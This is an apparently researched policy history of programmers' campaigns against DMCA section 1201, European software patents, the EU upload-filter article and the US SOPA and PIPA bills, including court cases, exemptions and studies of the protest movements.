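A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. The foreman said afterwards that the jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. The trial judge had already rejected ElcomSoft's constitutional arguments on much the same grounds as in Corley, so the acquittal did not weaken the statute. Prosecutors later won convictions against people who sold fake satellite television cards and chips for playing pirated video games. Jurors could probably see the harm in those products more easily.

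### Programmers as amateur lawyers

In *Code Is Speech* (2009), the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman argues that the protests over the Johansen and Sklyarov cases led open-source developers to describe code more often as speech and less often as property. The developers also became informal legal scholars. In her view, they drew on skills they already had, because they tinkered with law much as they tinkered with software.

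They also had some practice, because open-source developers need to know what a licence allows. Coleman's *Coding Freedom* describes how Debian, a volunteer-made version of Linux, admits new members. Applicants explain the project's founding principles in their own words, answer questions about its policies and then take technical tests. The written answers generally fill several dozen pages, and the process can take up to a year. Laboratorium's review of the book, *If Code Is Law, Then Coders Are Lawyers* (2012), summarises the history it tells as a conflict between expanding copyright and a movement that used copyright to keep software free.

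Coleman's research is better evidence of how the argument spread than of what it achieved. In the DMCA cases, judges accepted the argument but still ruled against the people who made it. But the protests brought technically skilled people into politics, and some stayed. Schoen joined EFF's staff, and Felten became a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House.

### Jailbreaking, unlocking and repair

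Since the courts would not strike down the ban, campaigners put more effort into the exemptions granted every three years. The Librarian had granted just two in 2000, but in 2010, at EFF's request, exempted jailbreaking, which means removing a phone's restrictions so that its owner can install software the manufacturer has not approved. Apple had objected that hackers might use modified phones to crash mobile towers. Later rounds extended the exemption to tablets, smart televisions and, in 2021, home routers. Publishing a jailbreaking tool remained risky, but hobbyists did so openly, and Apple usually responded by fixing the flaw they had used, not by suing them.

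Phone companies also locked handsets to their own networks. The Librarian had exempted unlocking in 2006 and 2010, but decided in October 2012 that customers now had other options, such as buying an unlocked phone, so the exemption would not cover new phones bought after 26 January 2013. Sina Khanifar, whose small unlocking business Motorola had once threatened with legal action, started a petition on the White House website. More than 114,000 people signed it, and in March 2013 the White House agreed that customers should be free to unlock their phones.

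In 2014, Congress passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which restored the exemption for unlocking phones and allowed owners to have somebody else do it. But Congress kept the three-year system, so a later Librarian could let the exemption lapse again, and it did not change the ban on tools. Representative Zoe Lofgren had proposed a bill to legalise circumvention for any lawful purpose, along with the tools for it, but it did not pass. Voters could easily understand why they should be able to take a phone to another network, and Congress did little more than allow that.

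In 2015 the Librarian of Congress let owners of cars and tractors break the locks on their vehicles' software to make repairs. The US Environmental Protection Agency had opposed this in July because owners might tamper with emissions controls. That September the agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its own diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Independent researchers who wanted to look for such cheating had risked breaking section 1201. The Librarian also exempted good-faith security research in 2015, but only for certain devices, and with a year's delay for most. The Librarian removed some of these limits in 2018.

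### The removal of youtube-dl

Most open-source projects now keep their code on a few hosting sites, so a copyright owner can often use the ban on tools without going to court. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America asked GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, to remove youtube-dl, a volunteer-written program that downloads online videos. The association argued that the program bypassed a YouTube lock and noted that the project's test files used songs by stars such as Taylor Swift. GitHub took the program down. Programmers reposted it elsewhere, as they had with DeCSS, and one put a copy in GitHub's public archive of takedown notices.

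EFF replied that there was no lock to break. YouTube sends every visitor's browser a script that works out where to find the video, and youtube-dl runs the script just as a browser does, without any secret key. GitHub restored the program in November, after a developer removed the songs from the tests. GitHub also promised to have lawyers and engineers review future claims under section 1201, to resolve unclear cases in the developer's favour, and to put $1 million into a legal defence fund. No US court has decided whether EFF was right about youtube-dl. In 2023 a court in Hamburg ruled against a small German company for hosting the project's website, so developers cannot count on every host being able to protect them as GitHub did.

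### *Green v. Department of Justice*

In 2016, Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, sued over section 1201 with EFF's help. Green, who looks for security flaws in widely used products, told the court that fear of the law had kept him from investigating certain devices, and that the 2015 research exemption was too narrow for his work. Huang wanted to sell a device called NeTVCR that would bypass the copy protection on high-definition video streams so that people could record and edit them.

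Green's own problem largely disappeared during the case, because the Librarian widened the exemption in 2018 and the courts decided that his planned book about circumvention would not count as a banned tool. Huang was less successful with NeTVCR. The district judge thought it would "eviscerate" almost every system for protecting video, and in 2022 the appeals court for the District of Columbia held that banning it would easily pass the First Amendment test. The two men then dropped their individual claims and asked the court to strike down the bans altogether.

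In its brief, EFF (2023) argued that section 1201 burdens a vast amount of lawful speech and that copyright owners rarely use it for its supposed purpose. It also argued that the exemptions amount to a licensing system for speech, in which the Librarian takes too long to decide and applicants cannot quickly get a judge to review the decision. The court rejected both arguments in August 2024. Pillard explained that judges strike down a whole law as overbroad only if its unconstitutional uses are far out of proportion to its legitimate ones. Many uses of section 1201 involve no expression, such as preventing changes to the software in a smart alarm clock, and others stop piracy.

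Pillard also denied that fair use includes a right of access. For example, a theatre critic cannot ignore a theatre's ban on photography to get a picture for a review. She suggested that the exemptions may discourage less speech than fair use does, because they tell a film-maker in advance what is legal, whereas fair use is uncertain until a court rules. This is true for people whom an exemption covers, but it does not help those who must wait up to three years to ask for one.

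The ruling still allows challenges to particular uses of the law, but such challenges are slow and expensive. Green's case lasted eight years, and the change that helped him most came from the Librarian of Congress rather than the courts.

### The 2024 exemptions and the current round

The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (October 2024) allowed the repair of commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants and let vehicle owners read the data that their cars and boats collect. Repair campaigners, supported by two federal competition agencies, had asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment, but the Register found too little evidence for such a broad class. She also refused to let libraries give people remote access to preserved video games. An older exemption that let people with physical disabilities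 adapt games to other controllers lapsed because nobody petitioned to renew it.

Researchers had also asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful output, which often involves wording prompts to get past a system's filters. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, considered the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but refused the exemption because she thought section 1201 was not the obstacle. Even with an exemption, companies could close a researcher's account for breaking their terms of service. She cited a study that found independent testers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because they could run them on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

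The NTIA disagreed. Although it accepted that section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, it thought some prompts might count as circumvention, and it believed academics who said the law was deterring them. Perlmutter's opinion may reassure researchers, but unlike an exemption, it does not protect them from a lawsuit.

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office has reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents objected to renewing it, so its supporters must make their case again. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. Perlmutter has suggested that Congress consider making some exemptions permanent, including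 the one for farm machinery, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

### A ban that lasted and tools that spread

Section 1201 was upheld. Its exemptions protect particular uses of locked works and do not exempt software simply for being open source. But the ban never made tools for breaking the locks hard to find. VideoLAN, a volunteer project based in France, has for years offered a free library that decrypts DVDs. In 2010 someone anonymously published the master key to HDCP, the video protection that NeTVCR was designed to bypass.

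Businesses had less room to ignore the law. 321 Studios, an American company that sold a popular DVD-copying program, lost to the film studios in court in 2004 and closed that year. Debian leaves VideoLAN's decryption library out of its system but offers a small package that downloads it from elsewhere. Manufacturers need a licence to sell DVD players openly, and it limits what the players can do. The encryption controls had a similar effect on ordinary products, but the software industry wanted those controls removed, whereas the film and record companies wanted section 1201 and were willing to pay for the lawsuits.

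The ban's harm to research is hard to measure, because nobody can count the studies that people decided not to begin, and those who say they were deterred usually want the law changed. Some cases are well documented, though. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken HDCP but would not publish the details, because he often travelled to the United States and feared prosecution or a lawsuit there. In 2005 Alex Halderman, a graduate student of Felten's, found that the copy protection on some Sony BMG music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. He and Felten spent several weeks consulting lawyers before they published, and during that time people kept playing the discs.

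## Two votes in the European Parliament: software patents and upload filters

While American programmers were fighting the DMCA, European programmers were fighting software patents, which threatened them more directly than copyright did. Copyright covers the text of a program, so someone who writes similar software from scratch does not infringe it, but a patent owner can stop others from using a method for up to twenty years, even if they thought of it themselves. Large companies can pay lawyers to search for patents, and they often trade licences with one another. A volunteer who gives software away has no income to pay royalties with and no way to count the copies.

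The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs from patents, but only programs "as such". The European Patent Office (EPO), which belongs to the convention's member countries and not to the European Union, reasoned that a program with a "technical" effect was more than a program as such. By 2002 it had granted over 20,000 patents on inventions that relied on software. National courts did not have to agree. British judges refused patents on business methods even where the invention made some technical advance, so a patent could be valid in one country and invalid in another.

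### What the 2002 proposal would have allowed

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and most then need the approval of both the elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. In October 2000 the Commission asked the public about software patents and received about 1,450 replies. *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*, by the political scientists Leifeld and Haunss, reports that 91% of them opposed the idea. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), the Commission acknowledged that open-source supporters had written most of the replies, but thought that the industry associations on the other side represented more jobs and investment. The Commission's economic evidence was weak. One study it relied on reported benefits from software patents in the United States,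 but warned that any move to strengthen protection "cannot claim to rest on solid economic evidence".

The proposed directive would have required every member country to grant patents on "computer-implemented inventions" that made a "technical contribution", meaning an advance in a technical field that was not obvious to a specialist. The standard example was anti-lock brakes, in which a program uses sensor readings of each wheel's grip to decide how hard to brake it. A new way of doing business would not qualify just because it ran on a computer. Applicants could claim a programmed machine or the process it carried out, but not a program on its own. The EPO had allowed claims to programs since the late 1990s. The Business Software Alliance, whose members included Microsoft and Apple, therefore complained that the proposal was too narrow, according to Pinsent Masons' *Software alliance criticises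 EU patent proposal*.

The Commission promised that nothing would become patentable that was not patentable already. This did not reassure programmers who thought that many of the EPO's 20,000 patents were illegal. The word "technical" gave them little protection either, since an EPO appeal board had decided in 2000 that every program is technical when it runs, because a computer is a machine. An applicant still had to show that the inventive part was technical. The directive would have most affected national courts, which would have had to follow something close to the EPO's approach. Patents that a judge might have struck down would have become safer to enforce, which was a substantial change even if the Commission was right that the directive created no new kind of patent.

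### The campaign and the first vote

The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), which programmers and small software firms had set up in 1999, coordinated the opposition. An alliance that included the FFII collected more than 435,000 signatures on a petition, according to ESP Wiki's *The EuroLinux petition*. Microsoft, Nokia, Siemens and SAP supported the directive, as did EICTA, the trade association for Europe's electronics and telecoms companies.

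Few members of the European Parliament (MEPs) understood the subject. Michel Rocard, a former French prime minister, chaired the culture committee and wrote its opinion on the directive because nobody else wanted to. In *Patents and Liberties*, Rocard (2009) admits that he knew nothing about software at first and could not check his own email. He spent months interviewing people on both sides. Some free-software activists struck him as badly behaved, but the companies hurt their case more by telling him that anyone who doubted patents was betraying French industry to the Americans or the Chinese. He also came to think that patents would shut out young programmers, who build on earlier programs and could not afford to pay for each one.

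On 24 September 2003 the Parliament voted 361 to 157, with 28 abstentions, for a heavily amended directive. The European Parliament's *Patent law* (2003) lists the main changes. An invention would count as technical only if it taught something new about using "controllable forces of nature", which are involved in braking but not in sorting a list. Making a computer run more efficiently would not be enough. Programmers could also use a patented technique without permission where they needed it to exchange data between two systems. The FFII had wanted MEPs to reject the directive, but after the vote it campaigned to keep the amended text, according to IT World Canada's *EU lobbyists support Parliament patent stance*.

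The ministers removed nearly all of these amendments in May 2004. They also added a provision the Commission had deliberately left out, which let applicants claim a program on its own under certain conditions. Several national parliaments were unhappy. The Dutch lower house told its minister to change the country's vote to an abstention, and Rocard recalls that Poland twice stopped the Council from confirming the deal without a debate. In February 2005 the Parliament asked the Commission to start again, and the Commission refused. The ministers formally adopted their text on 7 March. According to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Council's Common Position on a Directive on the Patentability* (2005), Spain voted against it and Austria, Italy and Belgium abstained. The Netherlands and Poland only attached statements.

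### Why the directive's supporters helped to kill it

The directive then returned to the Parliament for a second reading, where the rules favoured the ministers. To amend or reject their text, opponents needed a majority of all 732 MEPs, including those who stayed away. If they fell short, the text would become law. Rocard, now in charge of the directive for the Parliament, proposed a new set of restrictions, but the legal affairs committee rejected most of them in June.

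Opponents responded with 21 cross-party amendments. The first signatories were Zuzana Roithová and Jerzy Buzek, conservatives from the Czech Republic and Poland. The chief executives of Alcatel, Ericsson, Nokia, Philips and Siemens wrote to European leaders asking them to oppose Rocard's restrictions. On the eve of the vote neither side knew who would win, and Rocard thought each was about fifty votes short of a majority. Supporters of the directive hired a large boat to sail past the Parliament building in Strasbourg with a banner, and opponents blocked its way with inflatable kayaks.

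The large firms liked the ministers' text best, but they much preferred no directive to the Parliament's version. Without a directive the EPO would go on granting patents as before, whereas the amendments could have invalidated patents the firms already owned. The FFII wanted the amended directive, but preferred the existing law to the ministers' text. Rejecting the directive would therefore spare each side its worst outcome. Rocard also worried that MEPs voting separately on dozens of amendments would produce a contradictory text. He suggested rejecting the whole directive, and the political groups agreed.

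On 6 July 2005 the Parliament rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions (European Parliament, *Patent law*, 2005). It had never before rejected a common position, the Council's agreed text, at second reading. EICTA called the rejection a "wise decision" (Pinsent Masons, *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*). Pat Cox, a former president of the Parliament who was advising EICTA, said that "no directive is better than a bad directive" (Rettman, *Software bill better off in bin, Pat Cox says*, 2005). Hartmut Pilch of the FFII gave a more partisan explanation, saying that support for the 21 amendments had been growing, so big business chose rejection before it could lose (eWeek, *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal*, 2005).

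### What a study of the newspapers found

Leifeld and Haunss wanted to know how a coalition with little money had held its own against multinational companies. They collected 124 articles published between 1997 and 2005 in German, British, French and Polish newspapers. They extracted every reported statement that gave a reason for supporting or opposing the directive, which left 338 after they excluded ambiguous ones. They recorded who made each statement, when, and which argument it used. They then drew a network linking people or organisations that had used the same argument on the same side, with a stronger link for each further argument they shared.

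The network split into two camps. A pair of opponents shared 0.87 arguments on average and a pair of supporters 0.84, while a pair from different camps shared only 0.01. Both camps argued mainly about the economy, but opponents made 41 of the 55 statements about small businesses and 29 of the 47 about innovation. They also made almost all the statements about monopolies and about whether the EU was acting democratically. Supporters made more of the statements about the competitiveness of the European economy as a whole. More opponents than supporters appeared in the newspapers in all three periods the study covered (36 against 26 in the last), and opponents combined their arguments more consistently. Leifeld and Haunss conclude that this dominance of the public debate was a key reason MEPs rejected the directive.

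The study gives a plausible account of how opponents won over MEPs who had begun with no opinion, but it is less convincing on the final vote, because most of the directive's supporters also voted to reject it without having changed their minds about patents. The argument fits the 2003 amendments better, and it may explain why industry feared that more would pass in 2005. Newspaper articles also cannot show what an individual MEP found persuasive, as Leifeld and Haunss accept. They even suggest that the €4 million industry spent on the last stage may have had some effect, because without it the Parliament might have passed a clear ban.

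### Software patents after the rejection

Rocard hoped that the EPO would restrain itself because the Parliament was watching, but the office did not change course sharply. In 2006, in a case brought by Microsoft, one of the EPO's appeal boards again accepted a claim to a program stored on a disk. The EPO's president later asked its highest board to settle the limits of software patents, but in 2010 the board declined because it found no real conflict between the earlier decisions. In 2021 it ruled that inventors of computer simulations must meet the same tests as other applicants.

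Those tests still stop many applications, particularly for business methods, though applying them can take years. In 2004 the FFII challenged an Amazon patent on ordering a gift with one click. According to the FFII, the EPO revoked the patent about three years later for lack of inventiveness, restored it after Amazon appealed, and sent the case back for another hearing scheduled for January 2013.

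National courts continued to disagree. The English Court of Appeal adopted its own, stricter test in 2006. The most important limit on software patents came from the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* in 2014 that an abstract idea does not become patentable because a computer carries it out. The EU later created a single patent for most of its member countries and a specialised court, which opened in 2023. An offshoot of the FFII had challenged the plan in Belgium, fearing that such a court would side with the EPO.

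Parliament rejected the directive, and Europe still has no law that requires its courts to follow the EPO on software. But opponents never got the ban that MEPs had voted for in 2003, and companies kept nearly all the patents they had.

### Article 13 and the code hosts

In September 2016 the Commission proposed a new copyright directive. Under the existing law, a website that hosted its users' uploads was not responsible for an infringing copy if it removed the copy once it knew about it. Record companies complained that this let YouTube pay far less for music than services such as Spotify, which needed licences to play anything. Article 13 of the proposal would have made sites that hosted "large amounts" of uploaded works cooperate with copyright owners, for example by using "effective content recognition technologies". Critics called these upload filters, programs that check each file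 before the public can see it. YouTube already had one, which compared new videos with a library of recordings. Such programs cannot reliably tell a parody from a pirated copy.

The proposal also covered GitHub, where programmers upload enormous amounts of copyrighted code. Nearly all of them want others to copy it, and the same few lines may legally appear in thousands of projects, so a filter would raise many false alarms. Wrongly blocking a popular component might also break other software that depends on it. In 2016, a programmer withdrew an 11-line package called left-pad from a public code library, and developers around the world found that they could no longer build their own software.

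In 2017 the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, started the Save Code Share campaign. GitHub also lobbied, and explained to its users how to contact their MEPs. The campaign and GitHub asked lawmakers to change the definition of the platforms the article covered, a much smaller request than dropping the article. An early draft excluded only non-profit code hosts, so it would not have helped GitHub, which Microsoft was buying. The final text excludes "open source software-developing and-sharing platforms" whether or not they make a profit. On the day of the final vote, the FSFE announced that the EU had protected free software at the last moment.

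For everyone else, the article (by then renumbered 17) makes a commercial platform responsible for what its users upload unless the copyright owners have given permission. A platform without permission can escape liability only if it has made "best efforts" to get a licence and to block specific works that owners have identified. When an owner reports a copy, the platform must also remove it quickly and try to stop it from reappearing. Young companies with a small turnover have lighter duties. The article never mentions filters, and it forbids any general duty to monitor users, but a site that receives hundreds of hours of video every minute can hardly block a list of works without software that checks every upload.

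### The votes of 2018 and 2019

The Parliament first voted on the directive in July 2018, when MEPs decided by 318 to 278 not to open negotiations on the legal affairs committee's version. The vote only opened the text to amendment, though opponents celebrated it. In September the Parliament approved a revised version by 438 to 226, and its negotiators reached a deal with the Council in February 2019.

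By then more than five million people had signed an online petition against Article 13. The German Wikipedia shut down for a day in March, as the English one had in the US blackout of 2012. On 23 March tens of thousands of people marched in German cities, many of them teenagers who watched YouTube every day. The FFII also campaigned against the filters. Supporters of the directive said that Google, which owns YouTube, was behind the opposition, and some MEPs dismissed the thousands of emails they received as automated. Google did campaign hard, but it could not have produced crowds of that size alone.

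On 26 March, before voting on the deal as a whole, the Parliament voted on whether to consider amendments, including one to delete Article 13. MEPs refused by 317 votes to 312. Several said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button. Their corrections would have reversed the result, but under the Parliament's rules a correction does not change a vote. MEPs then passed the directive by 348 to 274. Nobody can know whether they would have deleted the article given the chance. Some who disliked it might still have kept it for fear of reopening the deal.

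The Council approved the directive in April, with six countries against and three abstaining. Germany could have blocked it by joining them. Its government had called upload filters disproportionate, but voted in favour and attached a statement saying it hoped to make the filters largely unnecessary.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the main duties to block uploads. The court refused on 26 April 2022, although it agreed with Poland that large platforms would in practice have to use filters, since nobody had been able to name an alternative, and that this restricts freedom of expression. It upheld the law because of its safeguards. Platforms may not use filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones, and they do not have to block material if they would first need to assess its legality themselves. Germany had already tried to put such safeguards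 into practice with a 2021 law, which generally stops platforms from automatically blocking clips of up to 15 seconds that a user has combined with other material.

### Why the second campaign failed

The 2019 campaign against Article 13 was far larger than the FFII's, whose 2004 march in Brussels drew between 500 and 800 people. But the FFII had spent six years learning patent law and could give MEPs replacement text with reasons for each line. The opponents of Article 13 also had experts, including the German Pirate Party MEP Julia Reda, who proposed detailed amendments, but most of their supporters joined late and just wanted the article deleted. The other side was also easier to sympathize with than in 2005. Small businesses had mostly sided with the programmers then, whereas supporters of the copyright directive could present it as a way to make Google pay musicians.

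Industry was divided both times, but what companies stood to lose if Parliament rejected the directive differed, and this probably mattered more than the size of the protests. The electronics firms could accept rejection in 2005 because they already had their patents. Rejection was worse for the record companies because they wanted to change the existing law. Some of them still asked negotiators in January 2019 to suspend work on Article 13, thinking that the drafts had become too weak, and for a few weeks the directive looked as if it might collapse as the earlier one had. Most of them supported it again once the deal was done.

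Procedure also mattered. In 2005 hundreds of possible amendments made the result unpredictable, which frightened industry into accepting rejection. In 2019 MEPs faced one vote on a long directive that also contained popular measures, such as better contracts for authors. MEPs had also been angry in 2005 that the Commission refused to start again. Contractor Calculator reported that PCG, a group for British IT freelancers, thought the directive would almost certainly have passed if the Parliament had not wanted to assert itself. By contrast, the Parliament's own negotiators had helped shape the 2019 deal.

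In 2019 programmers got sites such as GitHub excluded from Article 17. A similar exclusion would have been hard to grant in 2005, because software patents threatened the code itself and the companies that owned them did not want to spare open-source competitors such as Linux. Record companies had no interest in code, so excluding GitHub did not hurt them. In the terms used here, open source was *exempted*, and later European laws contain similar exemptions. The exclusion also gave the best-organised software groups less reason to fight the rest of the article, though the FFII kept fighting. GitHub still had to answer ordinary takedown demands, such as the one for youtube-dl in 2020. The exclusion depends on what a site hosts, so a programmer who starts a commercial video service must comply with Article 17 even if all its software is open source.

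## SOPA and PIPA, 2010–2012

Seven years before the European vote on upload filters, campaigners in the United States stopped two copyright bills, helped by a one-day shutdown of Wikipedia. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. US officials could already seize domain names ending in .com, because the American company that runs the .com registry must obey American courts. They could do little about sites with foreign-registered domain names and servers abroad. The bills would therefore have worked through American companies that led people to those sites or helped them earn money.

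### What the bills would have done

SOPA would have let the Attorney General ask a federal court for an order against a foreign pirate site and serve it on four kinds of company. Internet access providers would have had to stop their American customers from reaching the site within five days, for example by blocking its domain name. Search engines would have had to remove links to the site, payment firms would have had to stop processing its sales, and advertising networks would have had to stop doing business with it. PIPA provided for similar orders.

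SOPA would also have given copyright owners new powers. In the first version, an owner could send a notice about a site to a payment firm or advertising network, which then had five days to cut the site off unless the site objected. A revised version in December 2011 made the owner go to court first, but it still went well beyond the compromise Congress reached in the 1998 DMCA. Under the DMCA, web hosts remove a particular pirated copy when its owner reports it, but they need not search for copies or block whole sites (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, 2013).

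One clause of SOPA threatened programmers directly by letting the Attorney General seek an order against anyone who knowingly offered a product designed to get around the blocking. Opponents feared that this would cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, and Tor, an open-source program that hides its users' locations. People in heavily censored countries relied on both, and the US government had helped fund Tor.

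### The domain name system and DNSSEC

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, such as 156.33.195.33. The domain name system (DNS) translates memorable names, such as senate.gov, into those numbers. The owner of a name keeps the correct address on an "authoritative" server. Most people's computers get the address through a "recursive" server, usually run by their access provider, which looks up the answer and stores it for the next customer. PIPA would have required the operators of recursive servers to stop giving out the address of a blocked site and send visitors to a government notice instead.

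In May 2011 five specialists, including Paul Vixie and Dan Kaminsky, set out their objections in a paper. Vixie had led the development of BIND, a widely used open-source DNS program, and Kaminsky had found a serious flaw in DNS in 2008. The old DNS had no reliable way to prove that an answer was genuine, so an attacker who slipped in a false address could send someone who typed a bank's name to a copy of its website.

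Engineers had been working since the 1990s on a remedy, a set of security extensions called DNSSEC. The owner of a domain signs its records cryptographically and the user's software checks the signature, so only the Senate's technical staff can produce a valid answer for senate.gov. An internet provider that replaces a pirate site's address with that of a government notice cannot sign the new address with the site's key, so the software will reject it as it would a criminal's forgery. Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* that PIPA would require "the very behavior DNSSEC is designed to detect and suppress".

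Returning no answer instead of a notice would have solved only part of the problem, because the user's software could not tell whether a court order or an attack was the cause. If the software then accepted unsigned answers, an attacker could deliberately cause a failure and then send a forged answer.

The engineers also expected blocking to fail. Users could change one setting to switch to any of tens of millions of open DNS servers, many of them abroad, and a pirate site could offer software that did this for them. When US officials seized rojadirecta.com, its visitors moved to rojadirecta.es, which soon had about as much traffic. Someone who switched to an unknown foreign server to watch a free film would then use it for banking too. PIR, the organisation that runs the .org domain, had already warned Congress that an earlier bill would push people away from their usual DNS servers and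 the protections built into them.

In reply, supporters of the bill pointed out that network operators already filter DNS. One supporter published this argument under the title "DNS Filtering is Essential to the Internet", which the *Internet Engineers' Letter Urging Amendment of the PROTECT IP Act* mentions. But operators filter mainly to keep customers away from malicious sites. Customers want that protection and have no reason to evade it, while people looking for a free film have a reason to evade a filter that blocks it.

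The objection about DNSSEC was correct in principle, but DNSSEC was still unfinished. Crocker and colleagues admitted that few applications checked its signatures yet, and the main browsers never did, so countries that later ordered DNS blocking have mostly avoided a conflict with DNSSEC. The engineers also objected to only one part of PIPA, and would have accepted a bill that merely cut off a site's income. Writing on CircleID (2011) about a new letter to both houses of Congress, one of the five stressed that they all owned copyrights and did not think that "content wants to be free", which made it hard to dismiss them as friends of piracy.

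### From COICA to the House markup

The campaign began more than a year before SOPA. On 20 September 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had once questioned the Clipper chip, and Senator Orrin Hatch introduced the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA). The film and record industries supported it, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, which estimated that piracy cost the economy $58 billion a year. Within about a week, EFF published a letter from 87 internet engineers opposing the bill. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, started a petition that eventually gathered more than 300,000 signatures.

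The Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved COICA in November. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then placed a hold on it, an objection that makes it slow and difficult for Senate leaders to bring a bill to a vote, and COICA lapsed when that Congress ended. Leahy introduced PIPA as its successor in May 2011, and Wyden placed a hold on that too. The holds could not have stopped a determined majority indefinitely, but they gave opponents over a year to organise.

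Representative Lamar Smith introduced SOPA on 26 October 2011. His committee held a hearing on 16 November, with witnesses from the Motion Picture Association of America, the drug company Pfizer and Google, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Blast House Anti-Piracy Bill's DNS Filtering Provisions* (2011). Google was the only one opposed to the bill. That day, websites covered their logos with black bars for "American Censorship Day", which Fight for the Future, a new campaign group, helped organise. The blogging site Tumblr offered to connect users to their representatives by telephone and counted nearly 88,000 calls. Google, Facebook, AOL, eBay and others paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, which Slate considered the most significant development in the campaign so far. A few days later the Business Software Alliance, which had supported software patents in Europe,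 turned against SOPA.

The House committee began its markup, the session in which members amend a bill, on 15 December. Zoe Lofgren, Darrell Issa and a few others proposed dozens of changes, and the majority rejected nearly all of those it reached. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, had warned that the blocking would harm cybersecurity. In an article for ABC News (2012), the Center for Democracy & Technology, which opposed the bills, complained that most members had seemed content to admit they did not understand the internet and carry on anyway. The committee adjourned on 16 December without finishing. By then, Issa and Wyden were promoting an alternative, the OPEN Act, which would have cut off payments and advertising but left the DNS alone.

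### The boycott and the blackout

On 21 December the committee published a long list of SOPA's corporate supporters to show that business wanted the bill. Opponents could also use the list to choose companies to boycott. It included GoDaddy, a domain name registrar that customers could easily leave. The next day a Reddit user announced that he was moving 51 domain names to another company and suggested that others do the same. GoDaddy dropped its support for SOPA on 23 December.

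By mid-January the bills' sponsors were retreating on DNS blocking. Leahy offered to postpone that part of PIPA for further study, and Smith said he would take it out of SOPA. On 14 January the White House said in response to petitions with more than 50,000 signatures that it did not support the bills as written, and it objected specifically to interference with the DNS. The engineers had won most of their argument four days before the blackout. The campaigners went ahead with it because the rules on search engines, payments and advertising remained, and the Senate was due to hold its first vote on PIPA on 24 January.

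More than 2,000 Wikipedia contributors took part in the decision to close the English-language site for 24 hours on 18 January 2012. Reddit and Boing Boing also took their sites offline. Google stayed open but put a black bar over its logo and linked to a petition. Benkler and colleagues say only that thousands of sites took part, while Fight for the Future claimed more than 115,000.

The best-known figures came from the sites, and Geist (2012) collected them in a newspaper column. Wikipedia reported that 162 million people saw its blackout page and eight million looked up their representatives' contact details. Google reported seven million signatures. Geist compared Wikipedia's 162 million with the 111 million people who watched the 2011 Super Bowl, but the Super Bowl figure covers only American viewers, and the English Wikipedia has readers all over the world. Nobody seems to have made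 a reliable count of the calls to Congress, though Benkler and colleagues say several million people phoned or emailed.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, tracked the positions of members of both houses from their public statements. It counted 80 supporters of the bills and 31 opponents on 18 January, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. Supporters fell by only 15 while opponents rose by 70, so most of the new opponents must have had no public position before. On 20 January the Senate leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote on PIPA, and Smith put SOPA aside. Neither bill came back, so in this report's terms both were *defeated*.

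### Mapping the debate

Benkler and colleagues wanted to know who had shaped the opposition over those 17 months. They searched a large collection of blogs and news sites for the names of the three bills and checked by hand that the results were relevant. A program then followed every link in those stories to find more stories that mentioned the bills, and repeated the process until it found nothing new. The final set contained 9,757 stories from about 1,070 sites. The researchers then mapped the links between sites for each week or month. Each site was a dot, sized by the number of links it received, and a line joined two sites if one linked to the other. They also read many of the stories and spoke to some of the people involved.

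Specialist technology sites dominated the early debate. They published critical reports on COICA the day it appeared, when almost no general newspaper covered it. Over the whole period, 128 specialist sites published 3,272 stories, while 242 general news sites published 2,399. Techdirt, a small technology blog, received 337 links, more than any other source. EFF came second with 315, and the *New York Times* received 78. The page with the most links belonged to the American Censorship campaign.

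The campaign groups spread other people's work as well as their own. In January 2012 Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed attack on the $58 billion estimate. Few sites linked to it directly, but Techdirt wrote about it, and Reddit and EFF sent readers to Techdirt. Benkler and colleagues call this an "attention backbone", in which popular sites pass on work that few people would otherwise have read. They also found that the opposition included left-wing and right-wing groups from the beginning.

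Large companies and online communities became prominent only from mid-November 2011. Benkler and colleagues conclude that by then a small group of committed people had worked out the arguments and shifted the debate from the cost of piracy to censorship. They think this probably helped bring in the companies and communities, though they cannot prove how much. About a third of all the stories appeared in the week of the blackout.

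### Whether Google decided it

Others saw the result as one industry beating another. *Who cares about Reddit?* (2018), an article from the University of Sydney, argues that internet companies, rather than activists, were crucial to the result. Benton's *Playing the influence game* includes a similar view from the losing side. Mike Nugent of Creative America, a coalition of film studios, television networks and unions, complained that technology companies were protecting their business model and misleading their users.

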